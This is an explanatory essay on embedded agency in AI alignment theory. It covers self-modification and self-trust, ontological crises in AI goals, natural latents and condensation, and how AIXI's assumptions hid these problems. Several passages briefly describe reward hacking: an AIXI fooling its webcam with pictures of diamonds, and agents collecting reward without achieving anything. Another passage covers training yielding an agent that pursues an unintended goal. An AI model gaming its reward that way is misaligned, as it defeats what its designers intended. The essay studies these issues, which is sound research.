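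Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which selects the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying is a pure loss, so under the usual decision theories you should refuse. But committing to pay is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that already acts on the commitments it would have wanted to make has less reason to rewrite itself to make them binding.

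The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes *fairness*, meaning that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it is built. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation makes all the decisions, so there is no later decision to trust.

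A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, though it would have been better off if it had been rewritten to always press green. A theorem about this agent has to rule out such cases. Demski and colleagues first do so by assuming outright that the agent judges each action of a better policy to be better. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

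Their main theorem replaces it with a longer argument. The agent compares forcing one of its later choices with leaving that choice alone:

1. By a detailed fairness assumption, forcing the later choice is worth exactly as much as leaving it alone and supposing that it would have come out that way anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of choices, one now and one later.
3. The agent has *faith* in its own maximizing. It expects at least as much from the bare supposition "my later choice will be the one from the best pair", without knowing which choice that is.
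4. By a coordination assumption, the choice from the best pair is the one that its own decision rule will pick later.
5. The agent knows that it follows this rule, so supposing that it will do so adds nothing. Leaving the later choice alone is therefore worth at least as much as forcing it.

Unlike the first theorem, this one doesn't require the agent to foresee what it will choose. It assumes that each modification changes only one later choice and can't trigger further modifications, so it doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its whole design. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this limit a good deal but not remove it, because an agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences.

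The theorem relies heavily on the assumption of faith. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A chess player may reasonably expect to find a good move, but the theorem needs the agent's estimate to be at least as high as the value of the best one. The assumption plays the same role as the axiom that whatever a successor proves is true. Unlike that axiom, it doesn't lead directly to a contradiction, but the agent still starts with this trust instead of justifying it by reasoning.

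The argument also needs an agent that can estimate its own estimates, which brings back self-reference. Demski and colleagues suggest handling it with Christiano and colleagues' probabilistic framework, in which Fallenstein found the procrastination paradox. They would rather build on logical inductors, the betting markets for mathematical statements. But an updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. They conjecture that further conditions on those early beliefs would fix this, but they have not yet proved it.

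## Goals that lose their meaning when the model of the world changes

Research on whether an agent can trust its successors mostly assumes that they all describe the world in the same terms, but a successor that has learned better physics may describe it differently. An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects and states that its model of the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal assigns a value to each state in one ontology. The agent then replaces that ontology with a better one. The goal may assign no value to anything in the new model, and the agent can't plan until it fixes this. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

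One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on how atoms move, because that determines temperature. In a quantum model, atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

### Diamonds made of indivisible atoms

AIXI's goal never loses its meaning when its model of the world changes, because the goal concerns only its reward number. AIXI also never has to replace its set of hypotheses, because a new theory of physics is a program that had some weight from the beginning.

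Nobody can give AIXI a goal about the outside world. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the problem, describes an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmers would need to look inside each program AIXI uses to predict its observations and count the diamonds, but a program that predicts well can have any internal structure. It might simulate a universe in which a civilization evolves and works out what AIXI will see next. To count the diamonds in AIXI's own surroundings, someone would have to find the concept of diamond in that civilization's thoughts. Rewarding AIXI for seeing diamonds would only teach it to put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

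The tutorial therefore describes a hypothetical variant, AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of up to 10^100 classical atoms. All the simulations use the same format, in which a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects with exactly four other type-6 objects on their lists. The tutorial also gives the agent a rule for deriving its webcam images from a simulated universe, which sets aside most of the problem of naturalized induction.

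Then the agent sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, but none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is probably that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the output to the webcam. AIXI-atomic now tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. It isn't clear what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

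The programmers would have wanted the agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and then carry on. The tutorial calls this the *utility rebinding problem*, and facts alone cannot solve it. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but some have seven or eight, and the old goal doesn't specify whether these count. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on a reference site for alignment research, allows "any number of neutrons", but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that.

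The tutorial compares this choice, which seems arbitrary for carbon, to asking how much chimpanzees matter. A person who has only met humans and rocks can sort everything into people and things. Once that person learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts, they can no longer use the old categories to decide how much chimpanzees matter. The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, unless its concept of a programmer was also defined in terms of indivisible atoms.

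### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a goal automatically. Each ontology is a *finite state model*, which has a limited number of hidden states. At each step, the agent sends the model an action, and the model moves to a new state. A table *T* for each action gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The model then returns a sensor reading, and a table *A* gives the probability of each reading based only on the new state. The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, have different states but the same actions and sensor readings.

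The agent's utility function *U* gives a number to each state of the old model, O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones, so that each new state can take the value of its old counterpart. If the map is uncertain, a new state gets the average value of the old states it might correspond to. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly the same.

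To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new, which need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let each model approximate the other's predictions about the effects of actions and about sensor readings. For example, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly.

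De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*(P‖Q), which is zero if the distributions P and Q are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. With the sensor terms as de Blanc's prose describes them, the quantity to minimize is:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

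Here *x* runs over the actions. A simple search starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can move left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The natural answer is still to go to the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it thought.

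The map below is the best from ten searches. The third column shows the translated goal. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, which is to stand in the third square of the old corridor.

| New square | Old square under φ | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, about evenly | 0 | about 0.5 |
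| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as it should. De Blanc adds that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the two ends but not of the middle square, which returns to itself only 28 percent of the time. Predictions made through the old model are also poor from the middle square. Moving right from there takes the agent to square 4, but the prediction gives square 4 a probability of only about 36 percent and the right end about 50 percent.

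The original goal is unaffected because it concerns a place that the agent can see and that both models contain. The last column is harder to defend. An agent that wanted to be in the third square now goes to the fourth, which is correct if its programmers meant "next to the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". The map follows the first description. But both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor, so nothing in the old model shows which one the programmers meant.

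De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or if the two models use different time steps. In practice, de Blanc expects programmers to specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. That would prevent a crisis if the agent's new ontology belonged to the family, but the programmers of AIXI-atomic would not have thought to include one with nuclei.

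In the 2011 discussion thread on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a choice the paper doesn't explain. The corridor example supports the first reader's worry, because even with five squares, it raises a question about what somebody meant.

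### What an ontological crisis is not

A goal can be wrong from the start without any change of ontology. An agent that wants pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds has the wrong goal, but learning better physics won't make that goal unclear. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that lead to the same behavior throughout training but very different behavior elsewhere. It proves that training can then produce a capable agent that has a correct model of its world but pursues the unintended goal. In an ontological crisis, by contrast, the goal may have been exactly right in the old model.

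An agent might also decide to change its goal, perhaps because someone offers it a large enough reward. It can use its current goal to evaluate that offer. In a crisis, it can't do this, because its current goal doesn't apply to the options as it now understands them.

An ontological crisis differs from ordinary uncertainty. If an agent doesn't know whether a mine holds ten diamonds or a thousand, it can average over the possibilities, since its goal gives each of them a value. De Blanc points out that one could treat uncertainty about which model is right as uncertainty about which state the world is in. The agent would then have a single large model and a goal that covers only some of its states. It would still have to extend the goal to the others, and it couldn't learn how by observing the mine.

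### Does a learner ever leave its ontology?

Some critics argue that de Blanc's problem arises only in one kind of agent design. If an agent's prior and its goal use the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. Evidence only shifts probability among the hypotheses it already has. When none of them fits well, the agent either becomes more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are expressive enough, models the new data in terms of the old ontology. Either way, its goal still applies unchanged. AIXI-atomic behaves this way, and only its programmers discover that "carbon" no longer refers to what they had in mind.

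*Ontology identification* offers a second description of the same agent. Suppose that AIXI-atomic could also consider universes made of quarks, but that its goal gave them all the same value because they contain no type-6 objects. The agent would come to believe that it almost certainly lives in such a universe, but it would ignore that belief when choosing what to do, since no action there could affect its goal. Its choices would depend only on the tiny remaining chance that carbon atoms are basic. It would therefore behave exactly like an agent that gives quark universes no probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the same behavior is consistent with many combinations of a model and a goal, so recovering both from behavior requires further assumptions. Whether AIXI-atomic is "in crisis" therefore depends partly on which description we choose.

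The better reply to the critics concerns learners smaller than their world. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such a learner needs high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, and needs to move between these and more detailed ones. Models at different levels don't match perfectly. A contradiction between them may be harmless, because the high-level model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of them has to change.

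*Ontology identification* predicts that a realistic diamond maker will run into trouble long before it discovers new physics. Suppose a programmer finds the agent's concept of carbon by showing graphite and diamond to its webcam and noting which parts of the model become active. If the agent then finds a more efficient way to store its knowledge, the programmer has to find the concept again. Some recent designs make this kind of revision explicit. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), an agent can add, remove or refine elements of its own vocabulary, and it judges these edits by the representations they would let it reach.

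The critics are right about ideal Bayesian agents, so a crisis is not inevitable for every agent with a goal about the world. But their argument assumes a fixed set of hypotheses rich enough to absorb any discovery, which a small learner lacks. Such a learner still might not have to replace all its concepts, because it could keep a fixed format for the few things its goal mentions and revise everything else. Its programmers could then always find "carbon" in the model, but if the format turned out to be wrong, they would face the same problem as with AIXI-atomic.

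### Values above the level of physics

People have stayed interested in diamonds through several revolutions in physics, and the jeweler's trade did not depend on what a carbon atom was made of. Demski and Garrabrant suggest this is because everything people value exists only in high-level models, so people can keep their values when their knowledge of the low level changes.

A designer might try to copy this by attaching the agent's goal to a high-level concept, such as "that sparkly hard stuff", and letting later discoveries determine what the stuff consists of. *Ontology identification* describes this as promising but says it would need a theory of probability for models with several levels, which nobody had proposed even for agents with unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant also ask in a footnote what happens to values when the high level changes.

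In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) is less confident that people have solved the problem. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house, using a model that contains everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins and the new model contains none. Human models also treat oneself, other people and inanimate matter as basic. In these models, pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish only requires treating the object labeled "self" differently. A particle-level description of the world has no such labels.

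According to Dai, people keep their everyday ontology and add rules for consulting physics in particular situations, rather than translating their values into physics, so nobody has to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain. Dai calls this clever but doubts that it would work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. Dai also thinks that losing one's faith in God, a standard example of a human ontological crisis, is at most a mild one, because a world of gods, people and matter is much more like a world of people and matter than like a world of particles.

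Dai raises the possibility that no principled translation exists, in which case some people's sense that nothing matters would be justified. A commenter replied that the problem is more likely to be too many acceptable translations than none. Another commenter argued that high-level values already apply to the physical world, because a person's mind turns the world into a mental picture and then turns that picture into a judgment. This has the same form as de Blanc's solution, with the person's senses and brain in place of the map φ. It works as long as the picture still contains the distinctions that the values depend on.

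A third commenter distinguished finding out that something isn't basic from finding out that it isn't real. Someone who learns that apples consist of atoms can go on eating them. But if someone's morality depends on a free will that stands outside physics, and no such thing exists, there is nothing to translate that free will into. *Ontological Crises* (2018) makes a related complaint that the usual examples have fairly obvious resolutions. Demski and Garrabrant's point explains why so many of them do, because the change happens below the level at which people care. Their point is much less reassuring about concepts such as "person" or "pain", where the high-level concept is in question. When one commenter asked Dai for a real case in which this causes difficulty, Dai replied by asking when a fetus, or an animal, can feel pain that matters morally.

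### Which concepts carry over

If goals survive by being attached to high-level concepts, it would help to know in advance which concepts a better model is sure to contain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents explain these predictions with *latent variables*, quantities they don't observe directly, and Alice's may be quite different from Bob's. Each agent's latent has to account for the whole connection between the two parts, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Alice and Bob can also represent an agent's old theory and its new one.

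Alice wants a guarantee that, whatever latent Bob uses, anyone who knows its value could work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. They call such a variable a *natural latent*.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice's latent can be read off from either part alone, it is something they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. For the other direction, Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. So if every latent Bob might choose determines Alice's, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it separately.

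Temperature is their standard example. Either of two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion reveals almost nothing about the other. Any later theory that fully explains what the portions have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form, so the goal of de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent survives even if its new model does not include atoms.

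The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Unless the coin is nearly fair, it will be the same side both times. Wentworth and Lorell measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, knowing the second batch's result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first's. By their theorem, someone who knows the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result.

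Natural latents don't always exist, and the agents also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Goals raise a further difficulty because the guarantee is an average over what the agents expect to see. If a borderline case has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up, complete uncertainty about whether it counts as diamond adds only about a millionth of a bit to the average, but an agent that maximizes diamond could make that case common. The approximate guarantee is therefore weakest for the unusual states that a powerful optimizer might bring about.

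Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, reaches a similar conclusion for whole systems of concepts. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting the equations in a separate notebook with both tags saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. The notebooks correspond to latent variables. Eisenstat proves that if two systems both come close to the theoretical minimum for the same questions, they must approximately correspond.

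*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that Wentworth and Lorell's agreement between natural latents is a special case of this. It also explains when the minimum can be reached exactly. One requirement is that each latent can be worked out from any single answer it contributes to. Data that fall into distinct clusters come close to meeting this requirement, because one point often shows roughly where its cluster is.

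Demski notes that even an approximately perfect arrangement isn't always possible, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. The requirement that both systems answer the same questions also matters for goals, because an agent that stops asking the questions for which "diamond" was a useful concept has no reason to keep a notebook for it.

Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that concepts often converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the relevant concepts. Neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret, and engineers have merged separately trained networks. But convergence between systems doesn't ensure that any one system's concepts stay stable. *Before We Adapt* (2026) tested learned world models in changed physical conditions and found that they can struggle even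 when what they have already learned should be enough. A model can learn a latent state without representing the useful information stably, and a goal attached to that state would be no more stable than the representation.

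## Whether the separation of agent and environment hid these problems

Alexei has an easy time playing his video game, and Demski and Garrabrant write that his clean separation from the game makes this "partially" possible. A stronger claim would be that the separation alone hid all four problems of embedded agency. One test of that claim is to change AIXI's assumptions one at a time and see which change reveals each problem. Another is to check when each problem was first stated, since people who still kept agent and environment apart may have stated it anyway.

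### Three ways to hide a problem

A formal model can hide a problem in three ways. It may have no terms for the problem, just as a route planner for trucks that contains no bridge heights gives a driver no way to ask about them. An assumption may rule the problem out, as it would if the planner accepted only vehicles lower than any bridge. Or an assumption may make the answer trivial, as it would if the planner listed every bridge as ten meters high, so that every truck fit. AIXI hides problems in all three ways. Self-reference has two rows in the table because different assumptions hide the problems of predicting other reasoners and trusting one's later self.

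| Problem | How AIXI hides it | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a world that contains the learner | No terms for it | No hypothesis describes the process that chooses the actions |
| Evaluating actions not taken | Trivial answer | Actions are inputs, so the same program can run with any of them |
| Predicting other reasoners | Ruled out | The agent is more powerful than every environment it considers |
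| Trusting one's later self | Trivial answer | Every later choice is a perfect maximization |
| Keeping a goal when the model changes | Trivial answer | The goal is a reward number that every hypothesis supplies |

AIXI has a definite prediction for every action, but only trivially, because it treats actions as inputs from outside the environment. This is easy to mistake for a success, although the model doesn't explain where the prediction would come from if the action were just another event in the world.

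In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring point out that if the environment contains the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and always gives every other agent a reward of 1. The standard dualistic framework can't express this because its environment receives only actions, so two agents that act alike get the same rewards even if their code differs. Orseau and Ring also list questions that nobody could formulate in that framework, such as where the agent ends and the environment begins, what it means for an agent to die, and which universes would most probably have produced it. The last question doesn't arise there because the framework assumes that the agent exists from the first step.

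An environment that contains a second AIXI has an exact definition, because the second AIXI's response to every history is mathematically determined. The environment is missing from the prior only because no program can compute it.

Ontological crises are harder to classify. They could also go in the "no terms" group, because AIXI has no terms for the goal of making diamonds. But AIXI's own goal keeps its meaning in every new model, which de Blanc describes as a way to "sidestep" the problem.

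### Changing one assumption at a time

AIXI makes all the assumptions in the table together, so it is easy to blame one of them for the effects of another. The clearest example involves goals. De Blanc's agent in the corridor is dualistic. It has fixed sets of actions and sensor readings, which de Blanc treats as permanent features of its body, and nothing in the corridor can interfere with its thinking. But its goal refers to a place in its model instead of a reward, which is enough by itself to cause an ontological crisis.

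Putting the agent inside the world does not produce an ontological crisis either. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent that is a block of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid where simple local rules update every cell. The agent scores 1 for each step in which a certain pattern of cells, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in and destroy the heart, so the agent must avoid them. This agent is fully embedded, but its designers wrote the goal in terms of cells, the basic objects of its universe, and the agent need not contain any representation of the goal. Nothing it learns can therefore make the goal unclear. The assumption of a reward channel, not the separation of agent and environment, hid ontological crises.

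Demski and Garrabrant might disagree, since they list ontological crises among the difficulties of fitting a world-model inside an agent much smaller than the world. A small agent has more reason to revise its concepts, but an agent can be small without being embedded. A chess program, for example, is outside its board and still can't store all the positions that could arise on it.

The problem of mutual prediction also arises when agent and environment are separate. Two players in matching pennies affect each other only through the coins they show. Neither can read or damage the other's mind, so each is an ordinary dualistic agent whose environment contains the other. Each must still predict a player who is predicting it, which starts a regress. The main solution, reflective AIXI, also keeps the separation. It still sends its actions through a channel, but the reflective oracle makes its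 hypotheses as powerful as the agent. Wyeth and Hutter think this change also neatly resolves the trouble with joint AIXI.

Demski and Garrabrant describe dualistic agents as necessarily larger than their environment. If "dualistic" includes that assumption, then dualism did hide the problem. But the word then covers several assumptions, and the relevant one here is the agent's size, not its fixed channels.

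The self-trust problem came up in a design that was not embedded. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own code, but Orseau and Ring group it with AIXI as an agent that cannot predict, even in principle, that the outside world will change that code. They allow for an exception in which outsiders submit new code with a proof that it is better. The machine still meets the Löbian obstacle because it has to judge its own future reasoning. Dropping the assumption that the agent's decision rule never changes was enough to raise the problem.

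Orseau and Ring's own framework, in contrast, is fully embedded and avoids the Löbian obstacle. They notice that an embedded agent changes the world just by calculating, so any calculation of its effects must include the effects of that calculation. But their definition picks the best starting program, and they leave that program to handle self-reference as far as is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares built on this framework and ran into the obstacle when they specified how the agent itself decides whether to accept a rewrite. So the problem appears when the agent, rather than a theorist outside it, does the evaluating.

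The separation more plausibly hid the problem of action counterfactuals. Vladimir Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* describes about the simplest case in which the universe contains the agent. Somebody offers the agent chocolate if it says yes. The universe and the agent are both sentences of arithmetic, each can refer to the other, and the agent knows both completely. The agent says yes if it can prove that saying yes leads to chocolate, and otherwise says no. With this offer, it says yes and gets the chocolate. If saying no earns the chocolate instead, it says no, provided that arithmetic is consistent.

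Slepnev's agent does well, but its answer now follows from the axioms, and it has to reason about an answer that the axioms rule out. This setup and a worse rule for searching for proofs are enough to produce the five-and-ten problem, without unknown physics, other agents or a shortage of computing power.

Even here, "separation" is a little too broad as an explanation. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study keep fixed places for actions and percepts in their history, but can still end up dividing zero by zero because they predict their own actions. AIXI avoids this because it has no beliefs about what it will send through its action channel, not merely because it has the channel.

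The separation is most clearly to blame for hiding the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner, because changing the other assumptions doesn't reveal it. Stuart Russell gave up unlimited computation in 1995, five years before AIXI, with his theory of *bounded optimality*, which looks for the best program that a given machine can run. The program gets limited real time at each step, and the machine takes a default action if no answer is ready. Hutter also limited computing time and program length in a version of AIXI. Orseau and Ring point out that both theories still keep the agent outside its environment, and that the limited AIXI can't foresee changes to its own code any better than the original can. Joint AIXI lets hypotheses explain the agent's actions, but the places for actions and percepts remain fixed. An agent can represent what an anvil would do to its mind only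 if some hypothesis treats the machinery behind its choices as something that the world can change.

Not all the questions in naturalized induction depend on the separation of agent and environment. A comment on Bensinger's *Solomonoff Cartesianism* lists several that would remain even if a decision theory explained part of how to link physics to experience: which prior over universes to use, how to reason about physical laws and high-level objects together, how to handle self-reference, and how an agent can learn without being told in advance which parts of the world are its senses. Only the last question is specifically about the missing boundary between agent and environment.

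Assuming unlimited computation also hid some of these problems. AIXI gains nothing from a faster processor, so theorists using it don't have to explain why an agent would want one. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the serious limitation of reflective AIXI too, since it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat *recursive self-improvement*, in which each improvement helps the agent make the next one. The assumption also reinforces the separation of agent and environment. No computable world can contain AIXI, so a theorist who starts with AIXI and computable hypotheses cannot represent the agent in any of them. Unlimited computation exposes the five-and-ten problem, however, because a search finds the spurious proof only if it runs long enough.

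### Who noticed, and when

Critics on mailing lists had found parts of these problems long before the best-known work on them appeared. The dates of that work alone would suggest that the separation hid the problems thoroughly and for a long time. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, but de Blanc's paper on ontological crises came out in 2011, and Orseau and Ring's work on embedded agents followed in 2012. Fallenstein's note on the five-and-ten problem and Bensinger's first posts on naturalized induction date from 2013. Demski and Garrabrant grouped these problems under the name "embedded agency" in 2018 and 2019.

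In April 2002, Hutter invited the members of a mailing list to discuss AIXI. Wei Dai replied the next day that the agent's real objectives are hidden in the part of the environment that computes the reward. Unless that part is as intelligent as the agent, Dai argued, the agent will find ways to collect rewards without achieving anything, much as drug users do. Dai wanted to move the evaluation into the agent and let the agent's objectives concern the internal state of the environment. Otherwise, the theory could not explain why people care about things they will never observe, such as what happens after they die. Dai expected this change to be very difficult because there was very little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs.

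Two years after AIXI appeared, Dai identified the assumption that hid ontological crises. Dai did not describe such a crisis, because he did not ask what happens to such an objective when the agent's model changes. The first published attempt to solve the problem was de Blanc's paper, nine years later, though de Blanc had discussed its ideas with Roko Mijic in 2009. Philosophers of science had also long debated whether a word such as "mass" keeps its meaning when one theory replaces another, although they were not asking what an agent should then want. The problem therefore seems to have been neglected rather than unknown.

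The problem of self-trust has a similar history. In October 2004, Yudkowsky wrote on another list that a Gödel machine can't install a new proof checker unless it proves that whatever the checker accepts is true. Dai thought the machine needed to prove only that the new checker accepts the same theorems as the old one, but faster. Yudkowsky answered that faster is not always better, because if a program keeps pressing a button that gives it an electric shock, a faster version gets more shocks. The machine therefore has to assume that its present reasoning works, and Yudkowsky did not see how to add that assumption without running into the theorems of Gödel and Löb.

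Yudkowsky sketched a patch in which the machine would accept a new proof checker only if the old one would accept every proof that the new one accepts. But this would make some parts of the machine permanent, contrary to Schmidhuber's claim that it could rewrite all of itself. Yudkowsky also wanted an AI that could weigh the merits of different kinds of mathematics, which this test would not allow. He asked whether anyone knew of existing work. The next day, he described proofs about the expected utility of one's own reasoning as "unsolved, perhaps even unconsidered", while complaining that nobody can read even a millionth of the relevant literature.

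Logicians had known the mathematics since Löb published his theorem in 1955, and its application to agents seems to have been new in 2004. Schmidhuber (2005) discusses Gödel's limits on what a system can prove and concludes that they "should not worry us", because if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, humans can't do much about it either. The model's assumptions therefore did not hide these limits from the theory of ideal agents, and they don't explain why Schmidhuber judged the limits harmless.

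Economists knew about mutual prediction long before the theory of ideal agents addressed it. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem dates from 1993 and Nachbar's from 1997, while reflective oracles came in 2015. The related idea that similar reasoners can count on each other to act alike is older still. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), who study programs that read each other's code, trace it to Anatol Rapoport. He argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

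In May 2003, Yudkowsky proposed that in such cases an agent should decide as if it were choosing the output of its decision process everywhere that process runs, not just in its own body. He presented this rule as a disagreement with the consensus of game theorists, so he did not think they had overlooked the question. Mutual prediction is the clearest case of a problem that was familiar in one field and missing from another.

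The strongest candidate for a previously unknown problem is how to learn about a world that contains the learner. Orseau and Ring wrote in 2012 that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognize that something could alter its memory or its computer, which is the anvil problem. Their 2011 papers already let the environment modify the agent's code. The terms "dualism" and "physicalism" come from the philosophy of mind, where the view that minds are physical is old and widespread. But a philosopher can hold that view without saying how a learner should assign probabilities to universes that contain it. That question becomes pressing only when someone defines a general learner precisely enough for others to see what it leaves out. AIXI was defined that precisely, so it helped people find the problem even though its separation of agent and environment had hidden it.

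### Can you predict your own choice?

The question behind the five-and-ten problem has the longest history. Liu and Price ask whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding. For example, can a woman who is considering a job believe that she is 70 percent likely to take it? Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities make no sense, and Isaac Levi later gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Some philosophers find this view almost too obvious to argue for, and others think it is clearly false.

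Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) sets out two of Spohn and Levi's arguments. One begins with the idea that a person's probability for an event is the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose a woman slightly prefers tea to coffee, and a friend offers her a bet that pays her $20 if she drinks coffee and costs her $1,000 if she doesn't. She accepts and drinks the coffee. Her acceptance shows that she would drink coffee for $20, but not how likely she thought she was to drink it. The other argument is that probabilities for her own options would be useless, since she doesn't need to forecast her choice in order to make it.

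James Joyce replies in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that the case relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. That seems right about the betting argument. Betting odds are a poor measure of belief about anything the bettor controls, but that doesn't show that the bettor has no such belief. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), examines many of the arguments for the thesis and rejects them. He also warns that having claims with no probability causes problems for the usual formula for conditional probability, the same formula that gives 0/0 when an agent is certain it won't take the $10. According to the thesis, there are such claims every time anyone deliberates rationally.

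Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of the thesis, each of which resembles a way designers have handled the five-and-ten problem. The weak version forbids only assigning probabilities of zero or one to the options under consideration, which a grain of uncertainty in the prior also prevents. The strong version forbids assigning them any probabilities, and AIXI satisfies it because it assigns probabilities to percepts but not to its own actions. Levi defends the thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, but objects that even Rabinowicz's weak version has trivial counterexamples.

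On the strong version, a deliberating agent ought to have no beliefs about its own actions, so AIXI's lack of them is not a flaw. Liu and Price defend a form of the thesis by appealing to what philosophers call *transparency*. Roughly, a person normally finds out what she believes about the weather by thinking about the weather, not by studying herself. Similarly, she settles what she will do by thinking about what to do.

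The debate continues. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They promise not to make you do anything out of character, and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go walking. A decision to go would also give you a view of your future, but it would differ from the prediction because it would rest on your reasons for walking rather than on evidence about what is likely.

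*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that a free agent's action may sometimes be impossible to predict, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. The chicken rule gives a proof-based agent a limited form of this unpredictability. It prevents the agent from proving in advance what it will do, but doesn't prevent an outsider from predicting the agent's action.

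Computer scientists had also taken up the question before 2013. Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* discusses at length how a machine in a deterministic universe can make real choices even though only one of its options will ever happen. The theory of ideal agents had left this question out by treating actions as inputs.

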